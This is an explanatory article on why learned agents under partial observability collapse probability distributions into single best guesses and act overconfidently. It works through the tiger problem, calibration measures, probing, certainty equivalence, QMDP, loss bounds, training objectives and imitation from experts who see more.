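# How learned agents lose track of uncertainty and act overconfidently

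## What an agent knows, keeps and acts on

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A learned agent gets most of its behaviour from training, whereas older systems followed rules written by programmers. Self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models that operate a computer are all agents, and few of them observe everything that matters to their choices. For example, a car's cameras cannot see a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, and a language model working on a large program has usually read only some of the files.

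An agent should weigh each possibility that its observations leave open according to how probable it is. Many learned agents instead settle on a single best guess at some point between observing and acting, then act as if it were certain. Several different defects can cause this rash-looking behaviour.

### One decision from start to finish

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a small problem that later researchers have often borrowed. A robot stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open either door, or take a small penalty to listen. Whichever door the tiger is behind, the robot hears it on the correct side 85 percent of the time and on the wrong side 15 percent of the time.

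Suppose the robot listens once and hears a noise on the left. That sound is its observation. The robot uses it to form a representation, the internal numbers or written notes that store what an agent has taken from its observations. In a neural network, these numbers are the activations, the values that each layer computes from the layer before it. A language model agent may also keep notes in plain English. The robot then opens a door or listens again, depending on its policy, the part of the agent that turns a representation into an action.

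Real systems usually have more parts than this, and so more handovers, where one part passes its result to the next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn to predict the consequences of their actions, counts six stages, from the first observations to the feedback that follows an action. It gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, and its model predicts a clear path. The planner picks that path, which is the right choice given the prediction, so examining the planner alone would not reveal a fault. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

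### Belief states

The state of the world is the set of facts that matter to the task. In the two-door problem, the only such fact is the tiger's position. If the robot could see through doors, engineers would model its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only clues to the state, so the model also includes the observations the agent can make and the probability of each observation in each state.

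Here the agent needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a robot navigating an office building where many corridor junctions look alike. If it responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing at every junction that looked the same. It could instead remember its most probable location, which is sometimes enough. But a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark or ask for directions, and its most probable location alone doesn't indicate that it is lost.

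Their solution is the belief state, the probability distribution over possible states of the world, given everything observed and done so far. The agent revises it after each step by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, and $b'(s')$ is the new probability of state $s'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, so the sum gives the probability of $s'$ before the observation is taken into account. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of the observation in the new state, and multiplying by it favours states in which that observation was likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

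The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is behind each door. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. A noise on the left gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left door and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A second noise on the left raises the left door's probability to about 0.97, whereas a second noise on the right cancels the first and returns both doors to 0.5.

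An agent can also narrow down where it is from what it does not see. Kaelbling and colleagues put an agent in a row of four cells, the third of which is a goal it can recognise. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each of the other cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the four cells, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell rises to about 0.74.

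The belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has it, nothing else in its history helps it choose an action. A robot that has heard left, right and left again holds the same belief, 0.85, as a robot that has heard left once, so the two have no reason to act differently. With no limit on listening, Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the robot's best policy is to listen until it has heard one side two more times than the other.

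This guarantee depends on correct values of $T$ and $O$, which a learned agent seldom has. Instead, it learns a representation that summarizes the past, and whether that summary is good enough depends on how the agent uses it. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose the safe action.

### Three ways to keep a single guess

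A belief state needs a probability for every possible state, which is practical for two doors but not for a city street. Designers therefore often have the agent keep a point estimate, a single value used in place of the distribution. It can be the mean, the most probable value (the mode) or one random draw.

The choice between the mean, the mode and a random draw matters. Suppose the left door is one metre to the robot's left, the right door is one metre to its right, and the robot's belief that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.85. The tiger's mean position is then 0.7 metres to the left, where there is only wall. The mode is the left door. A random draw gives the left door 85% of the time and the right door 15% of the time. None of these values alone is enough to recover the 85-to-15 odds.

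Robot learning has used all three. In *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018) studied robots that do not know some physical property of their world, such as the length of their own legs. They compared their method with a policy trained in a simulator set to the average values, and with one given only the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observations most probable (this is the mode if every value was equally probable at the start). They also discuss posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world from its belief, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and draws again. In their view, an agent that commits to a single estimate, whether the most likely or a sampled one, can act overconfidently. On the two-door task, the policy given the maximum likelihood estimate did open a door too soon.

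Collapse here means replacing a belief state with a point estimate at any stage between observation and action. It can happen in prose as well as in numbers. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe that language model agents that summarise their history in free text tend to reduce the distribution to one account of the world. An agent might write "the tiger is on the left" instead of "the tiger is probably on the left". The paper's system gives each claim in the agent's notes one of seven labels, from "confirmed" down to "unknown".

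Collapse often does no harm. If the robot is still at the far end of the corridor and must walk up it whichever door hides the tiger, a best guess works as well as a distribution. The danger arises in an ambiguous state, where the evidence leaves open several possibilities that call for different actions. The agent may then take an overconfident action, one that would be best if the best guess were true but is worse in expectation, given the evidence, than an available cautious action. Opening the right-hand door after a single noise on the left is overconfident because, with the rewards that Kaelbling and colleagues chose, even a robot with one decision left does better to listen unless its belief in one side has reached 0.90.

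### Chance and ignorance

A probability can express aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

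A single probability doesn't show whether an agent knows the odds or is ignorant of them. The probability of heads is 0.5 both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. After ten heads in a row, it is still 0.5 for the fair coin but about 0.92 for the other.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge. Two classes that overlap when a model is given one measurement may separate cleanly when it is given another, in which case the apparent randomness came from a missing observation. The tiger is behind one particular door, and the robot could reduce its doubt by listening more, so in everyday terms the robot is merely ignorant. In machine learning, however, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's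 parameters, which more training data would reduce. On that usage the tiger's position counts as aleatoric, because even a robot with a perfect model of its own hearing would be unsure of it. Doubt about whether the microphone is right 85 or 65 percent of the time is epistemic.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of an agent's uncertainty may make no difference if the agent must choose immediately, but it matters when the agent can wait, decline to answer or gather more information. In the tiger example, listening again helps a robot work out which door the tiger is behind, but a robot that has never tested its microphone needs to practise on doors whose contents it can check.

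### Whether the probabilities deserve trust

An agent may keep a full distribution and still have the wrong one. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Likewise, a classifier that makes ten predictions with confidence 0.7 should get seven right. If it gets only four right, it is overconfident at that level.

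The most common summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

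Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The other 40 have confidence 0.6 and 24 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the predictions: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Pavlovic describes the weaknesses of this measure, two of which matter for action. First, it counts only the top probability. Two models may give the same confidence to "no creature" in front of a car but divide the rest differently between "animal" and "person". Both outputs get the same score, though perhaps the car should respond to them differently. Second, the measure can reward uninformative answers. In a set of ten pictures with seven cats, a model that always replies "cat" with confidence 0.7 scores a perfect 0. A robot that never listens and always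 gives the two doors even odds also scores 0.

The Brier score penalizes uninformative forecasts, even when they are calibrated. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower is better. A claim at 0.8 scores 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false. The robot that always says 0.5 scores 0.25, while a robot that listens once and reports 0.85 for the side of the noise can expect about 0.13, although both are perfectly calibrated. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) lists the Brier score among the proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it holds. Singh and colleagues used it on their agent's labelled notes and saw it fall from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode as evidence came in.

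### What a probe can show

Written notes can be read directly, but a neural network's activations are thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers read them with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given quantity from another model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run a trained model on inputs for which the quantity is known, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the quantity from them. For the robot, they would record activations after many sequences of noises and train the probe to predict the correct probability of the left door. Predicting only which door is more likely would be a weaker test, because a network that had kept only the mode would pass it.

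A probe's high score needs a baseline, because a probe can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights, and a powerful probe may simply memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who give the probe a second task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising, and subtract its score on that task from its score on the real one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, a low score suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it.

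Even a sound probing result shows only that the information is present in the activations. The probe is trained separately from the original model, and the procedure doesn't affect how the original model produces its output. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy, in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Showing that an agent uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether its action changes.

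### Four faults behind one rash action

The robot that has heard one noise on the left should hold a belief of 0.85 and listen again. The table gives four reasons it might instead open the right-hand door at once.

| Fault | What the representation holds | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty never entered the representation | "left" | "left" |
| A handover dropped it | left, 0.85 | "left" |
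| The policy ignores it | left, 0.85 | left, 0.85 |
| The distribution is badly calibrated | left, 0.95 | left, 0.95 |

An observer who sees only the opened door cannot tell these robots apart, but a fix that works for one may not help another. If the uncertainty never entered the representation, no improvement to the policy can recover it, so the designers must change the part that processes the sound or how it is trained. If the robot represents the probability but drops it in the handover, its designers must change the handover to pass that probability to the policy. They will probably also have to retrain the policy, because one that has received only single guesses has had no chance to learn how to act on a probability of 0.85.

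A policy that ignores the probability it receives will also ignore a better one, so the remedy is to change how the policy learns to choose actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three illustrative cases in which a language model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. The agent could see its whole grid, so these cases involve known facts and apply to uncertain ones only by analogy. They also point to a cause of bad actions that is not in the table, which is an agent whose preferences favour the wrong outcome. For example, a robot that did not mind tigers would open the door even if it had better probabilities.

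In the case of bad calibration, the policy is sound, since opening the door at a belief of 0.95 would be right if that belief were accurate. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when hearing is correct only 65 percent of the time, the robot should wait until one side leads by five noises instead of two. A robot that hears this poorly but assumes 85 percent accuracy will open a door at a lead of two, with a stated belief of 0.97. The true probability is about 0.78, so it meets the tiger about 22 times in 100 when it expects to meet it three times. The robot has kept a full distribution, passed it on intact and acted on it correctly, but it needs better data on how accurate its microphone is.

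## Decide whether a best guess is enough

Keeping a belief state takes memory, and choosing actions with one takes a great deal of computation. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a general partially observable problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method that works for all such problems is very unlikely to exist. Designers therefore have good reason to ask first whether a single best guess is enough for the task.

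Let $U(s,a)$ be the utility of taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$. The expected-utility rule weighs every state by its probability under the belief $b$:

$$a_b = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a)$$

The best-guess rule settles on one state $\hat s$, such as the most probable, and takes the action that would be best there:

$$a_{\hat s} = \arg\max_a U(\hat s,a)$$

The loss from guessing is the expected utility that the agent gives up by following the best-guess rule:

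$$L(b) = \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) \;-\; \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a_{\hat s})$$

The belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues measure in language models has the same form, except that they must estimate both the belief and the utilities from the model.

A separate quantity is the value of perfect state information, the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing:

$$I(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\max_a U(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a)$$

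If $I(b)$ is zero, some action is best in every state that is possible under the belief. Guessing any of those states then leads to that action, unless another action ties with it in the guessed state. If $I(b)$ is above zero, the loss from guessing may be zero or may exceed $I(b)$, so the designer also has to calculate $L(b)$.

### The tiger problem in numbers

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) introduced the two-door problem. In the version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the robot gets a reward of −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. To simplify the arithmetic, we also let the robot leave for a reward of 0, and we end the task when it opens a door or leaves.

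After one growl on the left, the robot's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. A robot that keeps only the guess "left" opens the right-hand door and expects to earn 10. The true expectation is

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

Walking away is worth 0, so the loss from guessing is 6.5. The value of perfect state information is 10, because a robot that knew where the tiger was would always collect 10, while one that doesn't know and must decide now does best to leave with nothing.

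If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the left side, opening the right-hand door is worth $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$. This breaks even at $p = 100/110$, or about 0.909. The threshold in Kaelbling and colleagues' version is slightly lower, at 0.90, because their robot cannot leave, so its alternative on the last decision is to listen, for a reward of −1.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were only 50, opening the door after one growl would have an expected reward of 1. If the penalty were 10, the threshold would be 0.5, and the robot would only need to know which side was more probable to choose between opening and leaving. Cassandra and colleagues saw this in the policies their algorithm computed. As they reduced the penalty, the best policy was to listen only once before choosing, and then not at all.

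The robot can also listen again. With probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, it hears a second growl on the left, which raises its belief to 0.970 and makes opening the right-hand door worth about 6.68. Otherwise it hears a growl on the right, its belief returns to 0.5, and it leaves. Listening once more is worth 0.745 × 6.68 − 1, or about 3.98, compared with 0 for leaving at once and −6.5 for opening the door now. The option to keep listening after that could only raise the 3.98.

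The two measures come apart as the belief changes. Suppose the robot must now open a door or leave:

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Best choice | Loss from guessing | Value of perfect state information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | leave | 45 | 10 |
| 0.85 | leave | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.97 | open right door | 0 | 3.3 |

At 0.97, knowing for certain would still be worth 3.3 to the robot, but the guess gives it the right action. At 0.50, the loss from guessing is more than four times the value of the information, because the robot gives up both the safe option of leaving and the chance to learn more.

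A badly calibrated robot can lose just as much. Suppose it has two microphones and treats their recordings of the same growl as independent evidence. It ends up with a belief of 0.97 when the correct one is 0.85. It calculates that opening the door is worth 110 × 0.97 − 100 = 6.7, opens it, and loses 6.5 on average. A smaller error might have done no harm, since at 0.90 the robot would still walk away. It therefore makes sense to check calibration most carefully for probabilities near the break-even point. An average over all predictions can easily hide errors there.

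### A mean can describe a state that never occurs

The tiger example used the most probable state as the guess. The mean can be a worse guess when it is not a possible state, like the tiger's mean position between the doors. Suppose a robot is driving down the middle of a wide corridor, and an obstacle ahead is equally likely to be one metre to the left of its path or one metre to the right. There is enough room to pass between the two positions. A robot that plans around the mean position assumes the obstacle is in the middle, where it never is. It swerves a metre to one side and hits the real obstacle half the time, although driving straight on would have been safe in both cases.

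An engineer who compared estimators by average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, would choose the mean even though it puts an obstacle where there is none. The mean is always wrong by one metre, so its average squared error is 1. Guessing "left" is exactly right half the time and wrong by two metres the other half, so its average squared error is 2.

Adding a variance doesn't fix this, because a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance peaks in the middle of the corridor. The representation has to keep distinct possibilities separate. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar case, a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. They point out that the usual engineering approach, a normal distribution updated by a Kalman filter, doesn't work for this robot.

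### When a point estimate loses nothing

For some tasks the mean is all the agent needs. Suppose a robot is $s$ metres from the centre of its lane, can move sideways by $a$ metres, and pays a cost equal to the square of its final distance from the centre. If its belief about $s$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s+a)^2\right] = (\mu + a)^2 + \sigma^2$$

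The best move is $a = -\mu$. Uncertainty makes the robot's result worse by the same amount whatever it does, so it can ignore the variance when choosing a move. The shape of the belief doesn't matter either. With the two-sided belief about the obstacle, the middle of the corridor would be the right place to stand if the robot's task were to minimize its expected squared distance from the obstacle.

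Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved early versions in the 1950s. It holds over many steps when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. In such a system, the best action is a fixed linear function of the mean. The agent's actions also don't affect how uncertain it will be later, so it gains nothing by acting to find out more.

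Few learned agents work in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For other systems, Bozkurt and colleagues bound how much an agent loses by treating an estimate as error-free, whichever estimator produced it. The bound is smaller when the estimates are more accurate and when neighbouring states have similar costs and lead to similar next states. If each observation is within distance $r$ of the true state and the agent treats the latest one as the truth, the loss is at most $2rK$, where $K$ grows with the number of steps left and with how steeply costs, dynamics and future value change between states. If observations occasionally have a larger error, of up to $R$ with probability at most $p$, then $(1-p)r + pR$ replaces $r$. For example, a sensor that is normally accurate to 0.1 metres but has a 2% chance of being wrong by 5 metres gives 0.098 + 0.1 = 0.198 metres. The rare failures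 contribute about half of this, so a designer who considered only typical accuracy would set the bound too low.

This kind of guarantee is of little use for the corridor obstacle, because the penalty jumps from zero to that of a collision within a few centimetres, which makes $K$ enormous. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out a limit that no smoothness condition removes. If the agent can observe the true state by accepting a penalty, a policy that treats its estimate as certain will never do so, because under that assumption the observation adds no information. A robot that acts on its best guess will never accept the penalty of 1 to listen for the tiger, however much larger the penalty for a mistake is.

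A best guess is also enough when every likely state calls for the same action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for this into a self-driving system. The car has a fast onboard planner and can query a slower, more capable model in the cloud about objects it doesn't recognise. To decide whether to send a query, the system generates several scenes that fit the sensor readings, runs the planner in each, and estimates how much identifying the real scene would reduce the planning cost. This "expected planning gain" approximates the value of information for that one task. The gain can be zero for a distant object, even a very uncertain one, because the car would take the same path whatever the object was.

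In a driving simulator, the system made half as many unnecessary requests as one that asked at fixed intervals. It also raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6 percent and, with moving obstacles, cut the time to finish by up to 26.2 percent. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the list of scenes. If none of them includes a pedestrian behind the parked lorry, looking there will appear to have no value.

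### The QMDP approximation

Between a single guess and full planning over beliefs lies a cheap approximation, which Cassandra and colleagues describe and which later work calls QMDP. First, the designer solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The agent then averages those values over its current belief:

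$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The approximation uses the whole belief to choose the current action but leaves out all uncertainty about the state after that, since $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will see the true state from the next step onwards. Cassandra and colleagues warn that the resulting policies take no actions to gain information and will be suboptimal in many environments.

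In the tiger problem, QMDP does listen after one growl, but for the wrong reason. Adding an action called "wait", which reduces the reward by 0.5 and gives the robot no information, shows why. The table gives the value each method assigns to the four actions at a belief of 0.85. In the last row, the robot can listen or wait once before it has to open a door or leave.

| Method | Open right door | Listen | Wait | Leave |
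|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| QMDP | −6.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Belief with one step of lookahead | −6.5 | 3.98 | −0.5 | 0 |

QMDP correctly values opening the door at −6.5. But it values listening at 9, because it wrongly assumes that after a penalty of 1 the robot will know where the tiger is and collect 10. It makes the same assumption about waiting, which has half the penalty, so the robot waits. Waiting leaves its belief at 0.85, so it waits forever. Without the wait action, the robot listens and opens a door only once its belief exceeds 0.991, which takes three more growls from one side than from the other.

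QMDP thus prevents the rash action by overestimating the value of any delay. It suits agents that will soon learn the state whatever they do, such as a car whose view clears as it drives on. It is a poor choice when the agent must act specifically to get information, as the robot does when it gives up some reward to listen.

### How much an inexact belief can cost

A learned agent's belief is rarely exact, so designers need to know how much error they can tolerate. Let $b$ be the correct belief and $\hat b$ the one that the agent uses. The total variation distance between them is

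$$d(b,\hat b) = \tfrac12 \sum_s \bigl|b(s) - \hat b(s)\bigr|$$

This is the amount of probability you would have to move between states to turn one belief into the other. If $R$ is the highest utility minus the lowest, then moving an amount $d$ of probability changes the expected utility of any action by at most $Rd$.

Let $a^*$ be the best action under $b$, and $\hat a$ the best under $\hat b$, which is the one the agent takes. Writing $\mathbb{E}_b[a]$ for the expected utility of action $a$ under belief $b$, one can split the loss into three differences:

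$$\mathbb{E}_b[a^*] - \mathbb{E}_b[\hat a] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}_b[a^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[a^*]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[a^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[\hat a]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[\hat a] - \mathbb{E}_b[\hat a]\bigr)$$

The middle difference cannot be positive, because $\hat a$ is the best action under $\hat b$. The outer two each compare one action under the two beliefs, so neither can exceed $Rd$. Therefore

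$$\text{loss} \le 2R\,d(b,\hat b)$$

This also covers the best-guess rule when the guess is a possible state. Keeping only $\hat s$ amounts to giving it probability 1, so the distance is the probability that the guess is wrong, $1 - b(\hat s)$.

For the tiger after one growl, the distance is 0.15 and the range is 110, so the bound is 33. The actual loss is 6.5. The bound is loose because of the first two differences. The first is 0 rather than 16.5, because leaving has a reward of 0 wherever the tiger is. The second is −10, the amount by which the robot wrongly prefers the door. The third is the full 16.5, the drop from the 10 the robot predicts to −6.5. The three add up to 6.5.

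With the miscalibrated belief of 0.97, the distance falls to 0.12 and the bound to 26.4, but the robot still loses 6.5. With a belief of 0.90, the bound is 11 and the loss is zero. The bound shrinks steadily as the belief improves, but the loss stays at 6.5 until the belief crosses the break-even point, then drops to zero. The bound alone guarantees a loss below 1 only if the belief is within 0.0045 of the truth.

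No general bound of this form can have a constant smaller than 2, though. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets, one that pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and one that does the reverse. The first state's true probability is 0.6, but the agent puts it just under 0.5, so it picks the wrong bet and loses 0.2 in expected payoff. The bound is only slightly above 0.2.

### Errors over many steps

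In a longer task, an inexact belief distorts the agent's predictions of later beliefs as well as its view of the present. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, provide a bound for this case. It applies to any summary of the agent's history, whether or not the summary is a probability distribution. An approximate information state is a summary that meets two conditions at every step $t$:

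- The reward predicted from the summary differs from the expected reward given the full history by at most $\varepsilon_t$.
- The predicted distribution of the next summary is within distance $\delta_t$ of its true distribution given the full history.

Suppose the agent plans as if those predictions were exact. With $T$ steps in all, its loss from step $t$ onwards is at most $2\alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon_t + \rho(\hat V_{t+1})\,\delta_t + \alpha_{t+1}, \qquad \alpha_{T+1} = 0$$

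Here $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the value the agent's model assigns to each possible next summary, and $\rho$ measures how much an error in predicting the next summary can change the expected value. For total variation distance as defined above, $\rho$ is the highest value minus the lowest. *Approximate Information State* omits the factor of one half from the distance and includes it in $\rho$ instead, so combining $\delta$ from one convention with $\rho$ from the other gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

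With a single step, $\alpha_1 = \varepsilon_1$. A belief that is off by $d$ mispredicts reward by at most $Rd$, which gives the bound of $2Rd$ again. Over many steps, the range of future value grows with the number of steps left, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the errors in both conditions are 0.01, the loss over 10 steps is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 101, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 100. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) derives a similar bound, also quadratic in the horizon, for agents that plan with an approximate model of how the state changes.

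Tasks with no fixed end usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) sketches a proof that, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, an agent whose summary recovers the belief to within a distance $\varepsilon$ can come within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best possible value. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and an error of 0.05, the bound is 40, which is the whole range of possible returns, from −20 to 20. These bounds guarantee that a good enough belief leads to good actions, but at the accuracies one might expect of a learned agent, they are little help in predicting whether a given agent will do badly.

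The two conditions may be more useful for testing what information a representation has lost. *AURA* (2026), a paper on robot memory, uses them in its analysis. In the tiger problem, suppose a summary records only the more probable side. It is "left" after one growl on the left, when opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5, and also after many growls on the left, when the expected reward is almost 10. Any single prediction of the reward for "left" must therefore be wrong by at least about 8.25 for some history. A robot that used the midpoint, 1.75, would open the door after one growl.

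Suppose the robot tracks only which side has more growls and by how many. Both errors are then zero, because this lead determines the belief and the odds of each possible next growl. The robot can follow Kaelbling and colleagues' best policy using the lead alone, without computing a probability. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine that wears out and whose condition the operator sees only by inspecting it. The operator can act optimally knowing just the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time since then.

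## Check whether the training objective removes uncertainty

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. When the evidence leaves several answers open, some losses are lowest if the network reports the probability of each answer, while others are lowest if it reports a single value. The loss usually takes only a line or two of code, so reading it is a quick first check for lost uncertainty.

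### The estimate that each loss produces

Suppose many training examples look the same to the network but have different correct answers $y$. For example, the robot has heard one growl on the left, and the tiger is on the left in 85 percent of such cases. The network gives the same output for all of these examples, so training pushes it towards the output with the lowest average loss.

As with the robot steering towards the centre of its lane, the average squared error for an output $c$ is $(\mu-c)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the answers among cases that share the same observation. This is lowest at $c = \mu$, so the network learns the conditional mean.

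With absolute error, $|y-c|$, a small increase in $c$ raises the error for every answer below $c$ and lowers it by the same amount for every answer above. The average error is therefore lowest when half of the probability lies on each side of $c$, so the best output is the median. Classification error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is $1 - p(c)$, which is lowest when $c$ is the most probable answer, the mode.

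Log loss needs a network that outputs a probability $q(y)$ for each possible answer. The loss is $-\log q(y)$ for the answer that turns out to be correct, and its average splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The network does not affect the first part. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the best output is the full conditional distribution.

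| Loss | Best output | After one growl on the left (doors at −1 m and +1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on position | mean | −0.7 m |
| Absolute error on position | median | −1 m |
| Classification error | mode | "left" |
| Log loss | full distribution | left 0.85, right 0.15 |

What the network predicts matters as much as the loss. If the target is 1 when the tiger is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, squared error (called the Brier score in this case) still produces the mean, but the mean is now 0.85, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Log loss can produce only distributions that the output layer can express. For example, a network that outputs a normal distribution cannot represent the two-sided corridor obstacle, whatever its loss.

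Designers also often train a classifier with log loss and then keep only its top class. In that case, the code that runs after the network discards the uncertainty, so changing the loss would not help.

### Imitating an expert that sees more

Many agents learn by imitation. The designer records an expert's actions and trains a policy to reproduce them. The expert may be a planner that reads the true state from a simulator, or a person who can see things the agent's sensors miss.

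Suppose a lorry has stopped in the middle lane of a three-lane road. One of the side lanes is also blocked, left or right equally often, but the lorry hides this from the student. The expert knows which lane is clear and swerves three metres into it, so the student's training data pairs the same view of the lorry with −3 half the time and +3 the other half. Training with squared error produces the mean, 0, and the student drives straight into the lorry. Swerving to either side would cause a crash only half the time, but, as with the corridor obstacle, it has a higher average squared error than the mean. Absolute error doesn't fix this, because every output between −3 and +3 has the same average error of 3.

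A student trained with log loss would learn to give each swerve a probability of 0.5. If it picks one at random, it enters a blocked lane half the time. With a penalty of 20 for a collision and 1 for braking, its expected reward is −10, compared with −1 for braking. But the expert never had a reason to brake, so the student can't learn to brake from a loss that measures only agreement with the expert.

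*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this difference between student and teacher the imitation gap and explains it by "policy averaging". If the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi^*(a \mid s)$, the student trained with log loss learns

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the student's observation $o$. This averages the actions that would be right if the state were known. Even QMDP, which averages values, would brake in front of the lorry.

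The gap is also wide when the agent should gather information. An expert that can see through doors opens the safe one at once and never listens. A student that copies it but can't see through doors opens one at random, with an expected reward of −45, although listening reduces the reward by only 1.

*IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for this problem in self-driving, demonstrates the effect with an agent that must find the goal in a maze in as few steps as possible. When a student with a partial view was trained on demonstrations from an expert with a full view, it never learned to explore and fell short of the best return possible with its view. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, the student quickly reached the maximum return. The failure therefore came from the mismatch between their views, not from imitation or the partial view alone.

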